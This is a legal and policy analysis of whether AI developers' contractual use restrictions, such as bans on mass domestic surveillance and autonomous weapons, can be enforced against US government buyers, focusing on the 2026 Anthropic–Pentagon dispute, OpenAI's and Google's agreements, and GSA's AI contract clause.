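# Whether contract clauses can enforce AI developers' use restrictions on government buyers

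## How use restrictions enter government AI contracts

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids the buyer of an AI system from using it for certain purposes, even lawful ones. Some AI developers have tried to include such terms in their contracts with the US government, especially the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The restrictions often concern domestic mass surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without a human. It is much less clear whether anyone monitors and enforces these restrictions or whether the companies only declare them. Governments routinely enforce contract terms against their suppliers, but here a supplier would have to enforce a term against the government, often on classified networks that the supplier cannot inspect.

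People also disagree about whether such limits belong in a contract at all. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief on the government's side in litigation over the issue. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should answer to the public. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, granted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that military decisions belong to the military. But he defended limits on the grounds that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that current models are too unreliable to run a weapon alone. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, the German broadcaster DW reported. The dispute is therefore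 more about who gets to rule out particular uses than about what the Pentagon says it plans to do.

### Usage policies, red lines and "any lawful use"

A usage policy is a developer's standing list of permitted and forbidden uses. Many use restrictions take their wording from such policies, but a policy does not bind a government agency until a contract adopts all or part of it, and the contract version can differ considerably from the public one.

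Anthropic's model Claude is the best documented case because a lawsuit put the details on record. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had a separate usage policy for Pentagon work. As of January 2026, this policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

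Those two prohibitions are Anthropic's red lines, meaning use restrictions that the developer says it will not negotiate away. A red line is a bargaining position with no legal force of its own, and a company can announce one that appears in none of its contracts. Amodei objected only to fully autonomous weapons, which take humans out of the loop entirely, and called partially autonomous ones vital to defense. He accepted that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026): mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

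An "any lawful use" clause, also worded "all lawful purposes", lets the government use the system for anything the law allows. It conflicts with a use restriction only where the developer forbids a legal use. Amodei's main example was surveillance using purchased data. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble those scattered records into a picture of almost anyone's life. A contract that bars mass domestic surveillance could stop an agency from doing this with Claude, if its wording covered purchased data. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency could do it as long as the purchase and the analysis stayed legal.

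### How the government buys AI

Whose terms govern a sale depends first on how the agency buys. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reviews the main purchasing routes. She notes that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that how far they can go depends on the route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

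Use restrictions most often enter government AI contracts through ordinary commercial purchases. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, tells agencies to buy commercial products whenever those meet their needs. Under the rewritten text in *FAR Overhaul*, agencies take commercial software under the license that the vendor customarily gives the public. The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are therefore the starting point. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem describe the theory behind this approach, which treats the government as a large but otherwise ordinary customer.

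The customary commercial license applies by default only to the extent that it fits federal law and will "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". An agency that decides it needs unrestricted use can say that a restrictive license fails the second condition. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, notes that the government can insist on broader rights, and that the software rule may not neatly cover every commercial AI service. The vendor generally has to agree to broader rights and may want more money for them. In practice, the default protects a vendor's usage policy until an important customer makes removing it a condition of buying.

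In the codified rule, *12.212 Computer software* (2026), the government "shall have only" the rights that the license specifies. The rewritten version uses "should have only". Elsewhere in the same section, the drafters changed "shall" to "must", so the softer word may be deliberate. It gives a vendor a slightly weaker basis for holding the government to the license's limits.

Many agencies get AI without a separate purchase, by switching on extra features such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini in office software they already license. The base agreement then covers those features. To change the AI terms, an agency would have to renegotiate the whole enterprise agreement, so the vendor's terms usually apply unchanged.

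Agencies can also order through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide program of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products and services. An agency that uses the schedule orders on the terms GSA negotiated with the vendor. If those terms include the vendor's usage policy, the agency generally cannot override it. Because any concession GSA wins also applies to every agency that orders, the industry was alarmed when GSA published a draft clause in March 2026 that would give the government's terms precedence over vendors' policies.

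Negotiated procurement under FAR Part 15 gives the agency the most flexibility within the ordinary rules. The agency and the vendor can write tailored terms on usage rights, data, transparency and oversight, and the vendor's public license has no special standing. But the process is slow and heavy on procedure, and Tillipman reports that agencies often avoid it for AI.

The Pentagon has another option, the other transaction agreement, which is not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress meant these agreements for research, prototypes and some production. No standard terms apply by default, so an agency can negotiate for broad usage rights and a developer for restrictions. The parties also set their own procedure for settling disputes. In 2025 the Pentagon used this route for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

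Finally, the government can get a model as part of another company's product. A prime contractor holds the government contract and builds the developer's model into its own platform. Claude runs on classified networks this way, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The developer's terms bind the prime contractor, but they bind the government user only if the prime contractor's agreement with the government includes them. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) warns that a developer's direct agreement with the Pentagon may therefore not settle how the military uses the model in the field. Pentagon officials seem to have taken the same view. When they complained that Anthropic had questioned one military use of Claude, they argued that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use.

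The contracting routes favor developers least in military work, where their red lines matter most. Vendor terms govern by default in commercial purchases, license add-ons and schedule orders, the routes an agency uses to buy a chatbot for office work. Anthropic's main military business ran through an other transaction agreement and other companies' platforms. On those routes, a restriction exists only if someone negotiated it and every contract in the chain includes it.

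### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. For a time nobody in government treated Anthropic's use restrictions as a problem. While they were in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

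The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. A January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" the rule for all Pentagon AI contracts. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations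 beyond its usage policies.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, an official finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help move the military to another provider. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

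Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. It accepted the term "all lawful purposes" but said its red lines would still apply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the deal was rushed, and OpenAI published amendments on March 2.

The two formal determinations against Anthropic followed on March 3, under separate statutes. In an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a federal appeals court called a refusal by Anthropic the impetus for one of them. The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The district court ruled one designation unlawful in August 2026, but the appeals court upheld the other in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United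 States Department of War* lists the appeals court case as still open in November, with Anthropic asking for a rehearing.

### What enforcement needs

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether two sentences restricting use would stay in a contract. Even if Anthropic had won, the restrictions would have needed much more to constrain anyone. Five conditions have to hold, and if one fails, the later ones matter much less.

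1. The restriction survives into the contract. An agency can make its removal a condition of the sale, as the Pentagon did, and a prime contractor can fail to pass it on.

2. The wording can be broken. If a term forbids only what the law already forbids, officials who believe their use is lawful will not think they have breached it. Such a term can still be worth having, because it turns a violation of the law into a breach of the developer's own agreement. But Tillipman observes that under an "any lawful use" standard the government is the first interpreter of the law, and in the moment often the only one.

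3. Someone can see a breach. Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. OpenAI says that it can verify compliance, because it runs the model in the cloud behind its own safety stack, the technical safeguards around a model that flag or block requests.

4. A remedy exists. The developer needs a right it can act on, whether to damages, to a court order or to end the contract, and the remedy has to arrive in time to matter. Tillipman expects disputes to take months or years to resolve, long after the contested use. A developer that can block a request technically depends less on this condition, provided the contract lets it keep the block in place.

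5. The developer can afford to use the remedy. A company that accuses the military of breaking a contract puts its other government business at risk, and perhaps its business with every defense contractor. Anthropic faced both for declining to sign a clause, without having accused the Pentagon of breaking one.

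## What the published restrictions say and who interprets them

Anthropic and OpenAI announced almost the same red lines, yet on February 27, 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. The wording of their restrictions explains part of the difference in treatment. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses whether or not they were legal. OpenAI's original terms forbade those uses mainly where a law or a Pentagon policy already did, so the Pentagon's lawyers would usually decide how much the restrictions covered.

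### The two sets of terms

Neither side has published Anthropic's contract. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026), drawing partly on private sources, says the contract contained both of Anthropic's red lines and that the weapons ban covered systems with no human involved in the decision to kill.

These bans are absolute but imprecise. "Mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and Anthropic has not published a definition of it. The ban also covers only surveillance of Americans. In a February statement that Poulson quotes, Amodei said Anthropic supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

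In the failed talks over a new contract, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over short phrases. The Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words created a loophole. If the Pentagon decided that an override was inappropriate for some weapon, perhaps because an enemy might hijack it, the promise would not require one.

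OpenAI published an extract from its agreement on February 28 and added two sentences on March 2.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | No "all lawful purposes" clause | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
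| Purchased data | No separate wording known | Not mentioned | Ban includes "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not to "independently direct" them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Unchanged |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No red line | Not to take over decisions that the same authorities reserve for a human | Unchanged |

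### What the qualifiers do

The weapons term applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". To show a breach, OpenAI would first have to find a rule that requires human control of the weapon in question. In Re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a post by a former CIA lawyer, notes that only a few statutes limit which weapons the military can use, and none of those concern AI. That leaves Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which instructs designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that the directive does not define "appropriate", that the US government calls the term flexible, and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

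*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that the exception cancels the ban and leaves "all lawful purposes" as the only limit. As long as the directive requires human judgment for a particular weapon, using ChatGPT to get around that requirement would breach the contract as well as the policy. But the Pentagon decides how far that restriction extends and could narrow it without asking OpenAI. Howard and Versweyveld read the contract's sentence on testing autonomous systems before deployment as merely describing the directive. A court might read its "must" as a promise to test the weapons, but that promise would not forbid them.

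On surveillance, the February text ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring, and it defined the constraints by listing existing authorities: the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA); and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. Some very large programs have run under those authorities. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites the nationwide collection of Americans' phone records, which lasted a decade under one FISA provision. Officials could have described that program as constrained because it had rules.

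Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, TechRadar reported. The March 2 addition was meant to answer those questions, and it contained three more qualifiers.

- **"Consistent with applicable laws."** This phrase might simply reinforce the ban, or it might limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favors the second reading, under which the Pentagon interprets the law and therefore the ban.
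- **"Intentionally."** An agency that expects to sweep up Americans' data, but is looking for someone else, can say that it did not surveil Americans intentionally. Tillipman warns that compliance may then depend on how officials describe a task, whatever its effects. An unnamed lawyer whose view Howard passed on was surprised that the ban did not extend to recklessness or negligence, which are easier to prove.
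- **"The Department understands."** The sentence on purchased data records the Pentagon's understanding of the ban, where the drafters could have written simply that the ban covers such data. This might help OpenAI, as evidence of what both sides meant. It might also give a hostile lawyer something to argue about.

Even so, the addition was an improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, said that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence goes beyond current law. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the addition a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about weapons.

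OpenAI reported one further concession, that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services. The company says the Pentagon "affirmed" this requirement, but the two sentences OpenAI published do not include it. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful but asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of the Pentagon run its requests.

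### A worked example with purchased location data

US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1 percent of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. Suppose a military command that is not an intelligence agency buys a similar dataset today and gives it to an AI model.

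An analyst first asks which phones visited a suspected militant camp abroad, and a few turn out to belong to Americans. All three versions probably allow this. Anthropic permitted foreign intelligence analysis, and the analyst is not looking for Americans. OpenAI's February text allows any lawful analysis, and under its March text the surveillance of those few Americans is not intentional. Anthropic could object only if it counted the mere presence of a million Americans in the data as mass surveillance.

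The analyst then asks who visited a mosque in Tulsa and later booked a trip to New York. Anthropic's ban may not apply, because one search for visitors to one mosque is arguably not "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's February text allows the search if it is lawful. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no current law prohibits this kind of analysis.

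The March text seems to forbid the search, which deliberately uses purchased data to follow Americans' movements. But Carson, who invented this query, showed how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could defend it. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" under FISA means acquiring communications, so analyzing data the government already owns would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, and this is a single search. Laperruque confirms that the government has argued for years that searching data it already holds is not surveillance. That argument is easier to answer than the one about single searches, because the amendment expressly covers the "use" of purchased data, and that word would have little effect if using such data could never count as surveillance.

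Finally, the analyst asks for a profile of every American in the dataset, listing each person's home, workplace, place of worship and regular contacts. This is close to Amodei's main example, and Anthropic's ban clearly covers it. OpenAI's February text allows it if Pentagon lawyers consider it lawful and some internal rule keeps it from being "unconstrained". The March text forbids it on almost any reading. The Pentagon's best remaining argument would be that it wanted profiles of everyone in the data and included Americans only incidentally.

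The result changes again if the people profiled live in the United States but are not Americans. *In Re Arkansas* notes that "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country temporarily. Anthropic's ban, as the court described it, also protects only "Americans", so it may have the same gap.

According to thezvi, the Pentagon refused to give up the analysis of bulk data on Americans in its last talks with Anthropic. If so, it is odd that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's March wording a few days later, and Bullock said this confused him too. Perhaps the Pentagon reads the wording as narrowly as Carson's hypothetical lawyer does, or its quarrel was more with Anthropic than with the restriction.

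### Whether the contract freezes today's law

A restriction tied to existing law weakens if that law is loosened. OpenAI says this cannot happen to its agreement because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to today's standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. The best evidence for this reading in the contract is that it cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023.

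Howard and Versweyveld reply that American courts judge whether an act is lawful when it is done, not when the contract is signed. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple had received free lifetime rail passes to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) involved savings banks whose contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", a phrase similar to OpenAI's wording. Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as holding that the phrase covered future laws too. They add that lawyers who want to fix the law at a given date write an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not shown one. They think a court might not enforce even that clause against the US government, because the government cannot sign away its power to legislate.

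This last argument is the weakest. In *Mottley*, Congress had outlawed what the contract promised, while the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will loosen. A Pentagon promise not to use ChatGPT in a certain way, even after that use became legal, would be an ordinary use restriction. Congress could still legalize the use, and the military could still do it with another product. Moreover, the banks won in *Winstar*. Congress was free to change the law, but the government was liable for breaking its promise to them.

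Howard and Versweyveld have a much stronger case about the published text, which contains no such promise. The date applies only to the sentence on testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, and the surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable" directives. The years in the statutes' names do not specify a version of the law either, since "the FISA Act of 1978" is the common name for a law that Congress has amended many times.

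Tillipman takes a middle position, arguing that nobody can judge how a freeze would work without the full agreement. Howard and Versweyveld accept that an unpublished freeze clause might exist but would find it surprising, since OpenAI presumably published the language that best supported its case. That seems right, and there is little reason to rely on the freeze until OpenAI produces such a clause. A freeze would also achieve less than it seems to, because current rules already let the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is appropriate in using weapons and let agencies buy Americans' data.

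### The Pentagon's other agreements in 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its model Grok on classified systems. Google followed on April 27 with an amendment to its existing contract, which a Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Both companies accepted "all lawful use" terms. xAI's exact wording is not public, and what is known of Google's comes mostly from a report by the news site The Information, which Reuters relayed but could not verify.

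According to that report, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and "should not" be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". This names the disputed uses more directly than OpenAI's February text. But "is not intended for" only describes a purpose, and "should not" is weaker than "shall not". The human oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the agreement would allow mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Before the signing, ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) described proposed language that would bar the use of Google's model in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. If both reports are accurate, the wording softened during the talks.

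Two other reported terms weaken Google's position further. The company has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safeguards. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had revealed a smaller part of its contract, and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

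On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon did not publish the terms. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether all eight had the same terms, whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, how xAI's earlier deal differed, and whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance.

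A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents in September, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a "System Oversight" section, but the government had blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that their contracts differ from OpenAI's, because the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

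The release also caused some confusion over OpenAI's terms. One document called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but the government then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The corresponding text in the February 27 version is redacted.

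None of this confirms the March 2 wording. On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision, and the document Biddle obtained predates the revision. OpenAI told Biddle in September that its signed agreement reflects all three of its red lines. That suggests some version of the restrictions survived, but it does not show whether "intentionally" or any other qualifier remains.

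### Scope and enforceability

The scope of a restriction is the set of uses it forbids. Its enforceability is whether the developer can do anything when the buyer violates it. Google's reported clause covers many uses but binds the Pentagon to very little. OpenAI's February text is firmer, using "shall not", but most of what it forbids was already forbidden.

A contract clause that restates the law still gives OpenAI its own claim if the Pentagon breaks that law, and the company says it could then terminate the agreement. This may matter in national security cases, where people who suspect the government is watching them often cannot get a court to hear their case. A company suing over its own contract would not have to prove that it had been watched.

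Such a claim works only when the use is clearly illegal. *In Re Arkansas* argues that an arguably illegal use does not breach a "lawful purposes" term, and that very little in national security is definitely illegal because courts have decided so few cases. Purchased location data is an example. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to get certain location records from phone companies. Laperruque writes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that buying similar data is different, and no independent court has ruled on the question. A developer that sued would have to win on an unsettled constitutional question before it could prove a breach.

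The scope of the restrictions also affects what a developer may block. Thezvi reports that both Anthropic and the Pentagon believed a developer would breach an unqualified "all lawful use" clause by building in refusals of lawful requests. On that view, OpenAI's March sentences matter even if nobody ever sues over them, because they give the company a contractual basis for safeguards against domestic surveillance. The weapons terms provide a much weaker basis for safeguards.

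### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

The Pentagon objects to flat prohibitions because somebody has to interpret them, and it does not want a supplier to do so. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would also have to know which uses each company allowed and what each meant by words like "mass".

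People outside the Pentagon share some of this unease. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make wartime decisions that are the obligations of states. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even the district judge who ruled for Anthropic in August left the Pentagon free to reject its terms and buy from someone else.

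This argument is strong against letting a supplier approve or refuse particular operations as they happen. It is weaker against a limit that officials accept in advance, because they can read it before they sign and buy another model for whatever it rules out. The argument also assumes that elected officials have made the decision in question. They mostly have not done so for purchased data, since Congress has left the practice alone and government lawyers have approved it in private.

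*In Re Arkansas*, by a former CIA lawyer, proposes procedural red lines instead. The developer could review new uses of its model and withdraw the model from bad ones. The contract would not have to define "surveillance" or "appropriate" years ahead, but the developer would have more say over individual uses, which is what Michael objected to most in Anthropic's position.

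## Government contract rules that override developers' usage policies

A standard government contract clause can override a developer's use restrictions without any negotiation. Agencies write these clauses, and their contracting officers (the officials who sign and manage contracts) insert them into every purchase of a certain kind. If a clause grants the government every lawful use and takes precedence over the seller's terms, the developer's usage policy stops binding the agency as soon as the seller signs. It then no longer matters who could detect a breach or sue over it. In 2026 both the Pentagon and GSA tried to impose such clauses. The Pentagon has mostly succeeded with the large AI companies, while GSA dropped its most sweeping terms after about three months.

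### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order that followed, quoted in *Tech leader* from the think tank R Street Institute, gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services.

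The memo limits what officials may agree to, so a contracting officer who might once have accepted a restriction to close a deal no longer can. It does not bind companies. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memo, describes how Hegseth also loosened the Pentagon's internal controls by classing testing, evaluation and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. It argues that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If so, the Pentagon took on more of that responsibility while making it easier to skip the procedures for managing risk.

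By the July deadline, OpenAI, xAI, Google and the other companies in the May 1 announcement had all accepted some version of "lawful use". OpenAI says its red lines still apply, so the Pentagon had not removed every constraint. It is unclear whether the under secretary has issued a standard text for the many smaller contracts that the order covers.

President Trump went further on June 5 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), he ordered "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Termination for convenience is the government's ordinary right to end a contract it no longer wants. Termination for default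 treats the supplier as having failed to perform, even if it only held the government to a term both had signed.

Crowell & Moring also expect the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, which could narrow OpenAI's weapons restriction.

### GSA's draft of March 6

GSA published its draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, three days after the formal determinations against Anthropic. The text is dated February 2026, so GSA probably wrote much of it while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating.

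Under GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the seller would grant the government an "irrevocable" license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Software companies normally respond to misuse by withdrawing the license, which these terms would have prevented. The draft therefore removed an important remedy as well as any restrictions on lawful uses.

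The draft also covered technical safeguards, stating that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies." GSA added that nobody had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Tillipman explains that this exception is hard to apply because developers cannot always tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training, the instructions they gave it, or a filter around it. The draft seemed to target the instructions and filters.

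She also points out that developers block many requests, such as medical or legal questions, because they do not trust the model's answers. Removing those blocks would have made it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful output, and GSA did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer that the model stated confidently. GSA evidently valued some safeguards, because it also wanted notice within seven days of any change that materially weakened "safety guardrails".

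The clause would override any conflicting policy, term or commercial agreement of the seller or the developer. This reversed the usual practice for commercial software, which starts from the vendor's own license. The seller would also be responsible for the compliance of every "service provider", defined as any entity that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. That definition covered developers that had never signed anything with the government.

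One paragraph would have allowed an agency and a seller to restore a use restriction by agreeing to revise the license and the ban on refusals in an individual order. Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms instead.

### GSA's reasons and the industry's objections

Tillipman criticized the draft but also made a good case for it. Most agencies lack the technical and legal staff to negotiate AI terms one contract at a time, so a strong default may be the only protection they get. There was also a reason to cover developers, since much of the operational risk lies with the company that runs the model, and a clause that bound only the company selling the finished product would give agencies little protection.

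These are good reasons to limit what vendors do with government data, to require testing rights and to preserve the ability to switch suppliers. They are much weaker reasons for the ban on refusals, since an agency can protect its data without controlling what a product refuses to do. The ban fits better with Hegseth's view that a supplier should not restrict lawful uses, a view GSA would have extended to civilian agencies.

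*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins of Jenner & Block, 2026) reports that the industry criticized the unlimited license, a ban on foreign AI components and GSA's informal procedure. GSA had released the clause as part of a routine update to the Multiple Award Schedule, without the formal notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. It first gave companies two weeks to respond, then extended the deadline to April 3.

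### The June revision and the final clause

On June 17, less than two weeks after Trump's memorandum, GSA published a revised draft that dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and the ban on refusals. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfill it.

The revision did not fully restore developers' usage policies, because the clause still took precedence over commercial terms. Whether a policy applies now depends on what the agency orders. If a policy forbids tracking individuals, it does not conflict with the clause when an agency buys a chatbot to summarize public comments, since that work requires no tracking. If the agency orders a tool for tracking individuals, the license covers that purpose and the clause probably overrides the policy. The vendor could still argue that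 the license extends only to features it sells commercially, and that its commercial product refuses such requests. Either way, an agency that wants a forbidden use would have to write it into the order, where the vendor can see it before accepting.

Pullin and colleagues note that the revision dropped the paragraph on changing terms in individual orders, so any adjustment would need the contracting officer's written authorization. The revision also applied to all GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, not just those on the Schedule.

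Contractors liked the new license but still objected to being responsible for other companies. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower grant. But sellers also had to pass duties to developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and PSC called those duties "unworkable". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

Civil society groups focused on a different part of the clause. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the June draft required sellers to ensure that their models complied. The FedScoop article *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that four groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected in a joint letter. Their objection also matters for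 use restrictions, because an official could call a model's refusal to help with surveillance ideological. Pullin and colleagues likewise warned contractors that the principles had practical implications for developers' built-in safety policies.

GSA announced the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, which has the force of policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation. It took effect on October 19 for new contracts, and contracting officers can choose to add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes from the June draft and does not list restoring the lawful-purpose license or the ban on refusals among them. GSA also cut most of the language on unbiased AI, but the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

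One new sentence may limit refusals more mildly. It requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". GSA was probably concerned with accuracy, since the March draft had required models to be truthful when responding to such prompts. But read literally, the final wording requires reasonable efforts to make the model respond, and a question about where someone went last week seeks factual information. A vendor could argue that "reasonable efforts" leaves room for safety policies.

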